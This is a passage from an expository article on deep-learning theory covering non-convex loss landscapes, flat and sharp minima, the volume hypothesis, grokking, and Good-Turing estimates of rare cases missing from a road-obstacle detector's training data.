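The worked case is linear regression with Tukey's loss, which is close to squared error for small errors and constant beyond a cut-off. Outliers beyond the cut-off don't affect the gradient, which is useful when a few measurements are badly wrong but makes the loss non-convex. In one experiment with a 200-parameter model, gradient descent started from 30 random points on each of 30 data sets. The runs on a data set nearly always ended at the same minimum when the ratio was above a threshold, and ended far apart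 when it was below.

The threshold depends on the noise. At the noise level the paper studies most closely, it is about 5 examples per parameter, or 1,000 examples for 200 parameters. Montanari and Saeed conjecture that the threshold lies exactly where the smallest curvature at the minimum reaches zero, and their simulations support this. Even above the threshold, false minima may exist far from the true parameters, where most examples are beyond the cut-off and the loss is nearly flat. Those minima have a much higher training loss.

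### Kinks that more data do not remove

Mei and colleagues' result depends on smoothness. Wang, Díaz and Jiang (2026) show in *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* that without smoothness, the sample's landscape may not be benign even when the distribution's is. They call a landscape benign if every local minimum is global and every other stationary point has a direction that curves downward.

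The problem is robust phase retrieval, a simplified version of a physics task in which detectors record a signal's intensity but not its sign or phase. The aim is to recover a vector x* with d components from n measurements (aᵢ·x*)², where each aᵢ is a known random Gaussian vector. The training loss is the average of |(aᵢ·x)² − (aᵢ·x*)²|, which has a kink wherever x fits a measurement exactly.

Averaging over infinitely many measurements smooths out the kinks except at the two correct answers, x* and −x*. The resulting population risk has no false minima. If x* has length 1, the risk has a local maximum at the origin and saddle points about 0.44 from the origin in every direction perpendicular to x*.

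The training loss often has false minima. At each one, x fits exactly d of the measurements, and the d kinks that meet there make the point a minimum. For any fixed d of at least 4, the probability that a sample has at least one false minimum stays above 0.136 in the limit of large n, and the expected number of false minima grows at least in proportion to n^(d/2 − 1). The researchers checked every candidate point in four dimensions, using 100 data sets of each size, from 12 to 64 measurements. At every size, more than half the data sets had a false minimum.

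A one-parameter example from the same paper explains how this can happen. Let the population risk be −t², which has a maximum at zero, and let the training loss be

−t² + c·|t|

where c is the mean of n independent standard Gaussian numbers. Half the time c is positive. Very close to zero, c·|t| is then larger than t², however small c is, so the training loss has a false minimum at t = 0. Increasing n makes c smaller but leaves the chance that it is positive at one half. If the sampling error were the smooth function c·t, it would only move the maximum from 0 to c/2.

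The false minimum becomes easier to leave as n grows. The training loss rises from t = 0 to its highest point at |t| = c/2, where it equals c²/4. Since c² averages 1/n, this barrier is typically 0.0025 for n = 100 and 0.000025 for n = 10,000. Full-batch gradient descent with small steps still can't cross it from a start at |t| < c/2. Stochastic gradient descent can, because the slope on a single example has a standard Gaussian number in place of the small average c. With a step size of 0.1, one update moves t by about 0.1, while at n = 10,000 the top of the barrier is typically 0.005 away.

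Wang and colleagues tested whether false minima stop a practical method from solving phase retrieval. They used a vector with 100 components and 2 to 12 measurements per component, and started the method near the sphere of saddle points, where the false minima in their proof gather. The method moved down the slope of the training loss in gradually shrinking steps, with random noise added to each step. Recovery rose sharply at around four measurements per component, and above that the method usually found the vector. Its starting distance from the sphere made little difference.

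It is unclear whether the method escaped false minima or rarely encountered any. Checking every candidate point is feasible in four dimensions but not in 100. The proof keeps d fixed while n grows, so it doesn't show how common false minima are with a few measurements per component.

### Escaping shallow minima by smoothing

Jin and colleagues designed an algorithm that provably avoids shallow traps, provided that the population risk is smooth. The algorithm draws random displacements z from a Gaussian distribution of width σ and averages

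z·[L(w + z) − L(w)]/σ²

This average estimates the gradient of a smoothed training loss, whose value at w is the mean of L over points near w. The algorithm steps against this gradient and adds a little noise to push the parameters off saddle points.

Blurring the one-parameter example with width σ replaces the kink with a smooth curve. The curvature at zero becomes −2 + 0.8·c/σ, which is negative when σ is greater than about 0.4c. For n = 10,000, a typical c is 0.01, so a blur wider than about 0.004 turns the false minimum back into a maximum. Too much blur would also erase real features of the population risk.

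If L and R differ by at most order ε^1.5/d everywhere, where d is the number of dimensions, the algorithm finds a point where the population risk has a gradient no longer than ε and no strongly negative curvature. It needs a number of loss evaluations polynomial in d and 1/ε. The researchers also proved that this tolerance for the difference is nearly the best possible. If the difference is larger by more than a logarithmic factor, there are problems on which every algorithm with a polynomial number of evaluations fails. With unlimited evaluations, the tolerance would be order ε^1.5, regardless of dimension.

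If the largest difference between L and R shrinks like √(d/n), as is common in uniform convergence bounds, the guarantee requires n of order d³/ε³. For 1,000 parameters and ε = 0.1, that is about a trillion examples, ignoring constants. Even with that much data, the algorithm may still find a poor local minimum of the population risk, because blurring on this scale removes only the local minima that sampling added.

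### Bad minima in the population risk

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, studied such minima in small neural networks. One network, the teacher, supplies the correct answers, and a second, the student, learns to imitate it. Both add up the outputs of a layer of ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The inputs are Gaussian, and the student follows the gradient of the population risk, so there is no sampling error.

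A student network with as many units as its teacher can represent the teacher exactly, but gradient descent usually doesn't find that solution. With 17 units in each network, only 13.09% of 10,000 random starts reached the global minimum. Most of the others ended at one of a few distinct loss levels, each corresponding to a particular number of student units that point away from the teacher's units instead of toward them. The remaining units adjust to offset the error, which brings the gradient to zero, so gradient descent leaves the reversed units as they are.

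Adding units to the student helps a great deal. Huang and colleagues call a student with more units than its teacher overparameterised. (This says nothing about the size of a training sample, which their population analysis does not have.) Their results for a 17-unit teacher were:

| Reversed units at the end | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
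| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

The remaining runs, nearly 19% of those with 18 units, ended in none of these groups.

An extra unit can turn a false minimum into a saddle point. If a student stuck at a false minimum gains a unit whose weights are all zero, its predictions and loss stay the same, but its weights can now change in new directions, some of which may reduce the loss. In an experiment, the weights were moved slightly away from a false minimum and gradient descent continued from there. The student with 17 units returned to where it had been, while wider students moved away.

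One extra unit removed the minima with a single reversed unit but not those with two or more, some of which have no counterpart in the narrower network. It is also uncertain how much a second extra unit helps. In a separate comparison of optimisers in the same paper, plain gradient descent with 19 units reached the global minimum in only 77.50% of runs, compared with 99.48% when the output weights were also trainable.

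No sample size would have helped the 17-unit student. Huang and colleagues show that one-pass stochastic gradient descent with small enough steps follows the same path as gradient descent on the population risk, so the student could train on unlimited data and still stop at the same false minima. Restarting would help more. If each start has a 13% chance of success, ten starts have about a 75% chance of at least one success, and the spread of final losses would show that the others were stuck. However, ten full training runs of a large network would be very expensive.

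### Only the path has to be benign

A benign landscape is a strong requirement because it concerns every parameter setting, including those that training never comes near. Many researchers have therefore looked for weaker conditions that need to hold only along the path gradient descent takes from its starting point.

One such condition, named after Polyak and Łojasiewicz, is that the squared length of the gradient is at least 2μ times the training loss, for some positive μ. A point with positive loss and zero gradient would violate it, so there can be no false minimum where it holds. If the steps are very small, the training loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. The condition makes this rate at least 2μL, so after time t

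L(t) ≤ L(0)·exp(−2μt)

The parameters therefore also travel a total distance of at most √(2·L(0)/μ). If the starting loss is 0.5 and μ is 1, they stay within 1 of where they started. The condition then only needs to hold within that distance of the starting point, and there can be any number of false minima farther away.

Researchers have proved conditions of this kind for very wide networks with suitable random starting weights. With enough units, small changes to many weights can together change the predictions as much as needed to fit the sample, so each weight barely changes. However, many of these proofs require networks far wider than those engineers use. A network whose weights barely change also behaves much like a linear model with fixed features, whereas practical networks learn their own features.

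A good path matters even where the loss landscape has no bad local minima. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs up a tree, multiplying signals together with trainable coefficients at each branch. If such a network can represent the target, a local minimum of the population loss is a global minimum whenever its parameters are as small as they can be for the function they represent. From any other setting of the parameters that is not already optimal, some path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever rising along the way.

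Gradient descent still cannot learn some targets in any practical number of steps. One is parity, which is whether an unknown subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Predictions based on all but one of the relevant bits are no better than random guesses, so partial progress does not reduce the error. Furman and colleagues link this difficulty to extremely flat saddle points. For parity on n bits, they found a half-learned solution at a saddle of order at least n/2. With 40 bits, the order is at least 20, so moving a distance of 0.1 from the saddle lowers the loss by at most about 10 to the power −20, ignoring constants.

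Road images are probably much easier to learn from than parity, because a detector that has learned only a few useful features already makes fewer errors than one that guesses. Still, training is not guaranteed to finish even if there are no bad minima, and phase retrieval suggests that it can finish despite them.

### The gap to large networks

The matching theorems cover much smaller models than engineers train. With all constants set to 1, the detector's 10,000 images satisfy the condition n ≥ p·ln p for up to about 1,400 parameters. The Tukey experiment's ratio of five examples per parameter would raise that limit to 2,000. A detector with a million weights would need about 14 million images under the first rule and 5 million under the second, and neither rule comes from a theorem about deep networks.

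Adding more images alone would not make the theorem of Mei and colleagues apply to such a network. Many ReLU networks have directions in weight space along which the loss is exactly flat. For example, doubling all the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out leaves the network's function unchanged, so the loss has no curvature in that direction. This violates the theorem's strongly Morse condition at any stationary point where the unit is active.

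With fewer examples than parameters, the training loss is flat in far more directions. Suppose the detector has one output, trains on squared error and fits all 10,000 images exactly. Each image contributes curvature in only one direction, so at least 990,000 of the million curvatures at that point are zero. The global minima of the training loss then form surfaces instead of isolated points, and the population risk need not be low at all of these minima. For an overparameterised network, the minima of the sample therefore do not match those of the distribution, and premise 2 has to rest on what gradient descent does in practice.

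Language models often have more training tokens than parameters. With 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a billion parameters comes close to satisfying the p·ln p rule, since ln p is about 21. But tokens in a document are not independent, and the networks also have flat directions, so the ratio alone doesn't guarantee that the sample's local minima match those of the distribution.

The data in these studies are also much simpler than photographs or text. Three of the models use Gaussian inputs (in phase retrieval, Gaussian measurement vectors), and Huang and colleagues' teacher is a network that the student can copy exactly. In real images, pixels are strongly correlated, and a network of the chosen size may be unable to reproduce the labels perfectly. These differences could make training easier or harder. Huang and colleagues warn that common simplifying assumptions may miss essential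 features of the landscape even in minimal networks.

The practical evidence that training reaches a low loss is more encouraging. In the random-label experiment, the network did not get stuck at a high loss, since it fitted both the true and the random labels perfectly. Ajroldi and colleagues could also predict the losses of their largest language model from runs on smaller ones. That would be difficult if training runs got stuck at widely different losses, but they could all still stop a similar amount above the lowest attainable loss.

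The makers of the detector can check this part of premise 2 more directly than the rest of their argument, because they can compute the training loss. If the detector still gets 15% of its training images wrong, they can try a wider network or another random start. If it gets almost none wrong, training hasn't got stuck in a local minimum with high loss, but they still have to find out how well the minimum it reached works on new images.

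## Which local minima generalise

Many settings of the detector's million weights fit all 10,000 training images, so premise 3 holds only if gradient descent tends to reach settings that also do well on new scenes.

Two hypotheses about the loss landscape would together explain why gradient descent tends to find minima that generalise. According to the flat-minimum hypothesis, a minimum generalises better if the training loss stays low when the weights are perturbed. According to the volume hypothesis, gradient descent tends to end in minima that occupy a large volume of parameter space. Flat minima have large volumes, so the volume hypothesis implies that gradient descent tends to find them. Each hypothesis needs its own evidence, because gradient descent might reliably find flat minima that generalise badly.

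### Arguments for flat minima

In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error is approximately constant. They argued that such a minimum has a short description, because its weights need little precision. Each doubling of the tolerance saves one bit per weight, so a weight between −1 and 1 takes about 6.6 bits to specify to within 0.01 but only 3.3 bits to within 0.1.

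Doubling the tolerance of every weight would shorten the detector's description by a million bits. That would tighten the compression bound, but the bound is uninformative for descriptions longer than about 7,200 bits. The shorter description is therefore a reason to prefer flat minima, but it doesn't guarantee that they generalise.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also wrote an algorithm that minimises the training error and the required precision together. They tested it on 200 noisy points in a plane, a task on which no classifier can have an error rate below 9.27%. Ten networks trained in the ordinary way ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit. Ten networks with the same starting weights, trained with the new algorithm, ended at most 0.25 points above it.

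Another argument concerns the margin, the distance between a classifier's decision boundary and the nearest training examples. Suppose a classifier has one parameter, a threshold, and the sample has a negative example at 1 and a positive one at 3. Any threshold between 1 and 3 classifies both correctly. A threshold of 2 can move by almost 1 in either direction before it makes an error. A threshold of 1.1 can move down by only 0.1, and it would misclassify a new negative example at 1.2.

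Small differences in flatness become huge differences in volume because the parameter space has so many dimensions. If the basin around one minimum (the surrounding region of low loss) is twice as wide in every direction as the basin around another, its volume in a space of d parameters is 2^d times as large. For the detector, a basin only 1% wider in every direction has about 10^4300 times the volume. An optimiser that picked at random among the parameter settings that fit the training sample would almost never end in the narrower basin. Gradient descent does not pick at random, so the volume hypothesis needs experimental support.

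Keskar and colleagues renewed interest in flatness in 2017 with a comparison of batch sizes. They measured how far the loss can rise within a small distance r of a minimum. In the slightly simplified form that Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, give, the measure is

sharpness(w) = max over ‖e‖ ≤ r of [L(w + e) − L(w)] / (1 + L(w))

Training with large batches tended to end in sharper minima and give worse test accuracy. A common explanation is that small batches produce noisier gradients, and the noise pushes the parameters out of sharp minima.

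In 2021, Foret and colleagues turned the idea into a training method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). It minimises the highest loss within distance r of the current weights instead of the loss at the weights themselves. Finding that highest loss exactly would be expensive, so SAM approximates it with one uphill step:

e = r · ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖

w ← w − η · ∇L(w + e)

Each update needs two gradients instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation, so some variants take the extra step only occasionally. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) uses this approach to train language models by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. It reports that the models more often solved a problem at least once in 256 attempts, with no loss of accuracy on single attempts. That is a gain in the variety of a model's answers, which is different from generalising better from a finite sample.

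### The rescaling objection

Dinh and colleagues objected that most measures of flatness depend on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying the weights of one layer of a ReLU network by a positive number a and those of the next by 1/a leaves the network's predictions, and therefore its generalisation, unchanged but can greatly change its sharpness.

A network with one hidden unit and output v·max(0, u·x) is trained on a single example with input 1 and correct answer 1. For positive weights, the squared error is (uv − 1)². The settings u = v = 1 and u = 10, v = 0.1 both fit perfectly and compute the same function. The largest curvature of the error at any minimum is 2(u² + v²), which is 4 for the first setting and about 200 for the second.

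Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum with some curvature has an equivalent, computing the same function, whose largest curvature is arbitrarily high. So if one minimum generalises better than another, it has an equivalent that generalises just as well and is sharper than the other. The measure of Keskar and colleagues, which uses the highest loss within a distance r of the minimum, has the same problem. Someone could shrink one layer's weights, scaling up the next layer's to compensate, until a perturbation of size r can set the whole layer to zero. The perturbed network then gives the same output for every input, which raises the loss.

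Volume also fails as a measure of flatness. In the example, the low-loss region follows the curve uv = 1 out to infinity, and its total area is infinite even though it keeps getting narrower. The same is true around every minimum of such a network where no layer is all zeros, so by this measure all of those minima are equally flat.

The objection shows that these measures of flatness cannot explain generalisation by themselves, but it leaves open whether gradient descent ends in badly scaled minima. Dinh and colleagues accept that flatter minima tended to generalise better among those that training had found in earlier experiments.

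### Measures that survive rescaling

One reply is to perturb each weight in proportion to its size. In the example, raising both weights by 1% raises the loss from zero to about 0.0004 at both u = v = 1 and u = 10, v = 0.1. A variant of SAM scales its perturbations this way.

Petzka and colleagues introduced relative flatness in 2021, a measure that multiplies the curvatures in a network's last layer by products of that layer's weights. If those weights become ten times as large and the earlier layers' outputs shrink to a tenth, the products rise a hundredfold and the curvatures fall a hundredfold, so the measure stays the same. They found that it tracked the generalisation gap more closely than most of the measures they compared.

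Invariance is easy to lose in practice, however. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) examines an easily computed upper bound that other researchers have used in place of relative flatness. The last layer of a classifier gives each class a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same vector to every class's weights raises all the scores equally, so the probabilities don't change. But the bound contains the squared length of the weights, which adding such a vector can increase without limit. Subtracting the average weight vector from each class's weights removes the problem.

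Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, tested the flat-minimum hypothesis with sharpness measures that don't change when layers are rescaled. They trained image classifiers with and without weight decay, SAM and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. The networks trained with these techniques often had sharper minima than those trained without them, yet generalised better. Even SAM often ended in sharper minima by these measures, so its success is weak evidence that flatness improves generalisation.

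Among the networks trained without regularisation, flatter minima correlated with smaller generalisation gaps. An engineer who looked only at those networks would conclude that flatness helps, but comparing them with the regularised networks would suggest the opposite. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness partly reflects how precise the task requires the decision boundary to be. In their artificial tasks, moving the classes closer together made the minima sharper even when the networks classified every new point correctly.

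Theory offers no general rule either. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) constructs a problem with a smooth, convex loss in which, with probability at least one half, the training loss has both a flat and a sharp global minimum. The sharp minimum has the lowest attainable population risk, and the flat one's risk is higher by a fixed amount. This is a worst-case construction, like Burla and Livni's.

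### Does volume decide where gradient descent ends?

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) states the volume hypothesis that, apart from the loss, relative volume is the main factor determining which networks gradient descent produces. If this is right, a network drawn at random from all those that fit the sample should do about as well as a trained one.

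The simplest way to draw such a network is guess and check: try random weights until they classify every training example correctly. If one in a million random settings computes the right function, this takes about a million tries on average, or fewer if another function fits first. That is much like choosing among a million models, for which the union bound required about 3,500 images, and the number of weights doesn't matter. A simple function can have this large a share because many different settings compute it.

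Guess and check takes far too long for more than a few dozen examples. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) replaces it with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. The paper uses networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so volume is the number of weight settings. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and records the training and test accuracy. It then makes accuracies it has visited often less likely to come up again. Once it visits all of them about equally often, the amount by which it has adjusted each accuracy's likelihood shows how many settings have that accuracy. The longest run took 645 hours.

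For a network with about 76,000 weights on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, the test accuracies were as follows:

| Training images | Most common accuracy among networks that fit | Gradient descent | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

With 30 images, gradient descent found networks far better than typical networks that fit the same images, so volume alone cannot explain its success there. This gap was smaller with 600 images than with 30 for all three architectures, on both MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, although in one case it rose between 300 and 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and the architecture matters more as data accumulate. This would reconcile earlier experiments, which contradicted the hypothesis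 on samples of up to 32 examples and supported it on larger ones.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) proves results about the volume hypothesis for matrix factorisation, a simplified model that treats a network as a product of several matrices. In this model, the hypothesis fails when the network is wide compared with its depth and holds when it is deep compared with its width.

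### Good minima that are too small to find

If large minima generalise well, why does a network trained on 60 images do so much worse than one trained on 60,000? The network trained on 60,000 images also fits the 60, so it is a minimum of the small sample's training loss too. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, tested whether such minima are too small for gradient descent to find.

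Their method starts at a trained network and moves the weights in a random direction until the training loss reaches 0.1. If r is the distance covered and d the number of parameters, the estimated volume of the basin is

V ≈ (volume of the unit ball in d dimensions) · (average of r^d over the directions)

They used 500 random directions for each network. To reduce the effect of rescaling, they scaled each perturbation to the size of the weights in the layer or filter it affected. Estimating a single volume took 50,000 passes over the data set.

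The MNIST network had two hidden layers, of 256 and 128 units. It reached a test accuracy of 97.7% when trained on all 60,000 images and 67.5% when trained on 0.1% of them. Fan and colleagues measured the basins of both kinds of network in the training loss of the small sample alone. The networks trained on the full data set had much smaller basins than the networks trained on the small sample, even though they generalised far better. The same was true on CIFAR-10, where a similar network's test accuracy was 52.8% with all the data and 19.7% with 0.1% of it.

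So good minima already exist in the small sample's landscape, but they occupy too little of it for gradient descent to find them. As the sample grows, all the basins tend to shrink. The basins of networks trained on little data shrink fastest, because their loss on the new images is high and soon exceeds the threshold. What remains is the basin of a network that generalises better, which is now relatively large. (That it survives is partly built into the experiment, since it was the added images that shaped this network. The more informative result is how small its basin was before.)

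For the detector, this would mean that a network trained on a million road images, including the original 10,000, is also at a minimum of the training loss on those 10,000. But the detector's makers cannot expect gradient descent to find that network from the 10,000 alone, however many times they restart.

In the image tasks, the basin's largest radius followed a power law in the sample size n:

r_max ∝ n^α

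For the MNIST network, the exponent α was about −0.18, so ten times as much data shrank the radius by about a third. That divides the volume by roughly 10 to the power 43,000, because the network has about 235,000 parameters. The law held over a thousandfold range of sample sizes, but α depends on how the measurement is done. It was −0.26 with a loss threshold of 0.01, and −0.09 when the researchers didn't scale the perturbations.

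Most sharp minima generalise badly, so searching for them would not help. When Fan and colleagues added mislabelled images to a sample, networks that fitted the enlarged sample had smaller basins on the original sample and generalised worse. Adding mislabelled images amounting to about 3% of the sample was usually enough to shrink the basins noticeably.

On a fixed sample, flatness and accuracy rose together in these experiments. Small batches gave larger basins and better accuracy than large ones, as Keskar and colleagues found, and SAM also increased both basin size and accuracy. But SAM raised MNIST accuracy only from 97.7% to 97.8% with all the data, and from 67.5% to 67.8% with 0.1% of it. Using all the data instead of 0.1% raised accuracy by about 30 points and made the minima sharper. Flatness can therefore help compare networks that different optimisers found on the same sample, but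 not networks trained on samples of different sizes.

The volume estimate counts only points that a straight line from the minimum can reach without leaving the basin, so it always understates the true volume, which is often infinite. It is also an average over sampled directions, and it depends almost entirely on the direction in which the basin extends furthest. In 235,000 dimensions, a direction in which the basin extends 1% further counts about 10^1000 times as much. Sampling more directions therefore tends to raise the estimate, so it is useful mainly for comparing networks. Those comparisons came out the same way with 50 directions as with 500.

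A larger source of uncertainty is that Fan and colleagues compared the minima that training found with minima from larger or mislabelled samples, not with every model that fits the training data. Pakman and colleagues did count every model that fits, but in a different kind of network, and on 30 images gradient descent did much better than it would have by choosing models in proportion to volume. Gradient descent may therefore avoid very small basins without choosing in proportion to volume.

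There were exceptions on a two-dimensional spiral task and in modular arithmetic, where training on larger samples sometimes ended in basins that were not the largest available. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small basins of the same kind may add up to a large total volume, but they did not measure it. All their tasks were small, and they say it is unknown whether language models show the same pattern.

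### Fitting first, generalising later

Modular arithmetic also provides the clearest cases of grokking, described by Power and colleagues in 2022, in which a network fits its training set early but does badly on new examples until much later. Numbers in this arithmetic wrap around like hours on a clock, so 60 + 50 is 13 modulo 97. A network can memorise the answers in its training set or learn the rule that produces all of them. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures the delay as the number of passes over the data between reaching 99% accuracy on the training set and 98% on held-out examples.

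A common explanation of grokking, in which a network generalises long after it fits the training data, is that solutions that memorise compete with solutions that generalise. Memorising reduces the loss quickly, but the network must store every example, so a larger sample needs larger weights. A rule takes longer to learn, but the weights it needs don't grow with the sample. Once the training loss is near zero, regularisation such as weight decay still favours smaller weights and can slowly move the network to the rule. With too few examples, memorising needs smaller weights than the rule does, and the network may never switch. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that even some linear models grok, and that researchers can calculate the delay in these models from the sample size, the regularisation and the geometry of the problem.

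The threshold for generalising can be quite sharp. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026), every run on an arithmetic task fitted its training set within 1,500 steps. When the training set contained enough different integers, accuracy on new ones reached 90% at about the same time. With fewer, accuracy rose over tens of thousands of steps or stayed below 90% to the end. The boundary was between 4,000 and 8,000 integers for numbers written in base 8, but near 500 for base 6. The way inputs are written can therefore change the sample size a task needs more than eightfold.

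Fan and colleagues saw grokking in arithmetic modulo 97 when the training set contained about 33% of all possible examples. At 31% and 30% it still happened, but took longer. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) reports that earlier experiments often found faster generalisation as the training set grew beyond the threshold, but *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves that in one simplified model with weak regularisation, the delay grows with the sample.

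Grokking does not fit the flat-minimum hypothesis well. As Fan and colleagues extended training from 500 to 5,000 passes, the training loss hardly changed and test accuracy rose greatly, but the basin shrank steadily. The final network has a short description, because it computes a short rule, but it lies in a sharp minimum.

Han and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2025. They trained networks with an added term that stopped relative flatness from improving, and found that this hindered the move from memorisation to generalisation. They measured flatness only in the last layer, while Fan and colleagues perturbed every weight, so both findings could be correct. But the added term used a bound that takes little compute and that Opazo criticises, because it can push two networks with identical predictions in different directions. In Opazo's own long training runs on CIFAR-10, such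 terms suppressed generalisation, but the evidence that they specifically delay it after memorisation was less consistent. It is still unclear whether flatness causes the late improvement in generalisation.

The detector's makers should not count on longer training to improve it. When Fan and colleagues trained their MNIST networks for many more passes over the data, test accuracy barely changed.

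### Flatness and shifted data

At a flat minimum, the loss changes little when the weights change slightly. It might also change little when the inputs change, and some results support this. In 2021, Cha and colleagues designed a method to find flatter minima by averaging a network's weights over many points during training. They reported better accuracy on kinds of images that were absent from training.

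Andriushchenko and colleagues found less support for a link between sharpness and generalisation in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023). They used sharpness measures that allow for rescaling and included large pretrained models fine-tuned on new tasks. Sharpness was related more closely to training settings such as the learning rate than to test error. In several cases, the sharper models had lower error on shifted data.

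Newer tests also weaken the case for flatness. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that regularised networks were often both sharper and more robust to perturbations than unregularised ones. The regularised networks' predicted probabilities also matched their accuracy more closely. The tests compared training methods, so they don't show that sharpness itself made the networks robust.

Walter and colleagues (2026) tried to derive a guarantee from flatness by using the bound on relative flatness to calculate how far an input can move before the loss on it rises by a given amount. The derivation failed because they assumed that the slope is zero on every example at a minimum of the training loss, when only the average slope has to be zero. Suppose the sample has three identical images, two labelled "obstacle" and one labelled "clear". The best prediction is a probability of two thirds for "obstacle".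 At that prediction, the slopes on the three examples cancel, but none of them is zero.

In a small example of this kind, Opazo found that the loss rose more than 210 times as much as the formula allowed. He then tested five networks trained on CIFAR-10, moving the internal features of 2,048 test images in the direction that raised the loss fastest. For shifts of up to 0.3% of the features' length, the loss rose by more than the curvature term in every case. Small changes to an input can therefore raise a network's loss even when the network is at a flat minimum.

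For the detector, sharpness is a property of the average loss over the training images, 99% of which show daytime roads. So a setting that fails at night could be nearly as flat as one that works, particularly if both fit the 100 night images. The makers can still try SAM and keep it if it lowers the error rate on held-out images. But a gain of 0.1 percentage points, like the one on MNIST, would be two of their 2,000 held-out images, too few to distinguish from chance.

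## Cases the sample contains rarely or not at all

According to premise 4, a good average is good enough, even for rare cases. To examine this separately from premise 5, suppose the company's customers drive exactly where and when its camera cars did. The training and deployment distributions are then identical. In both, 1% of scenes are at night and one in 10,000 shows an overturned lorry.

### The chance that a case is missing

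A single independent image misses a case of frequency p with probability 1 − p. All n images miss it with probability

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

If one image in 10,000 shows an overturned lorry, a sample of 10,000 images has a 37% chance of containing none, and a sample of 30,000 has a 5% chance. One such image may not be enough to learn from, and a 95% chance of getting at least ten requires about 157,000 images.

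Combinations of conditions are rarer still. If overturned lorries are as common in night scenes as in day scenes, one scene in a million shows an overturned lorry at night, and a sample of 10,000 images has a 99% chance of containing none. The formula also assumes that scenes are independent, but consecutive frames are not.

### Estimating what the sample lacks

A sample gives evidence about the total probability of all the kinds of case it lacks, which statisticians call the missing mass. This is useful because nobody can look up p for a case that nobody has thought of. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed an estimate of the missing mass during their wartime codebreaking. The estimate is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by the number of examples.

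Suppose the main obstacle is a car in nine of 20 road images, a pedestrian in five, a cyclist in three, and a horse, a fallen branch and a shopping trolley in one each. Three kinds appear only once, so about 3/20 of new images, or 15%, should have a main obstacle of a kind that these 20 lack.

The estimate works because a kind with frequency p adds, on average, nearly the same amount to the estimate as to the missing mass. It adds p(1 − p)^n to the missing mass. It appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1), and dividing by n gives its contribution to the estimate, p(1 − p)^(n−1). Summed over all kinds, these differences make the estimate too high on average by less than 1/n. *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011) lists this bias, which shrinks as n grows, among the estimate's advantages.

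*Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) shows that the typical error of a single estimate is at most about √(0.608/n), or 0.8 percentage points for 10,000 images. It is often smaller. If the company found 120 kinds of image that appear once and 60 that appear twice, the estimate would be 1.2%, with a typical error of about 0.15 points. The missing mass itself also varies little from sample to sample. According to a bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the probability that it exceeds its expected value by ε or more is at most exp(−ε²n), which is about 0.01% for 10,000 images and an excess of 3 points.

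These errors are small in absolute terms but can be large compared with the probability of a rare case. Suppose the overturned lorry is the only rare kind and has probability 0.0001. A sample of 10,000 images has a 37% chance of containing no overturned lorry, in which case the estimate is 0 but the missing mass is 0.0001. It also has a 37% chance of containing exactly one, in which case the estimate is 0.0001 but nothing is missing. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator can be reliable in this relative sense for every distribution.

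The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If the company groups the horse with several dogs as "animals", it has one fewer singleton and a lower estimate. If it treats every photograph as its own kind, the estimate is 100%. The estimate is also only a total, so it doesn't show which kinds are missing or how dangerous they are.

### What the average hides

If a kind of scene makes up 0.1% of the data and the detector gets it wrong half the time, those errors add 0.05 percentage points to the overall error rate. The 2,000 held-out images would contain about two such scenes and one such error. Even if the detector got every night scene wrong, instead of 20% of them, its overall error rate would rise only from 2.2% to 3.0%.

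If one scene in 10,000 contains an overturned lorry, a fleet of cars that meets a million separate scenes a day would meet about 100 overturned lorries a day. The makers could allow for the harm by counting each missed lorry as 1,000 ordinary errors, so that missing all of them would add 10 percentage points to the weighted error rate. But weighting doesn't add examples to the data, and 2,000 held-out images have an 82% chance of containing no overturned lorry.

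Training also uses an average, so a single lorry image in a sample of 10,000 contributes one ten-thousandth of the weight in the average gradient. With batches of 100, it affects one step in every 100. If a parameter change would help on the lorry but slightly hurt on thousands of ordinary scenes, the average gradient points away from that change.

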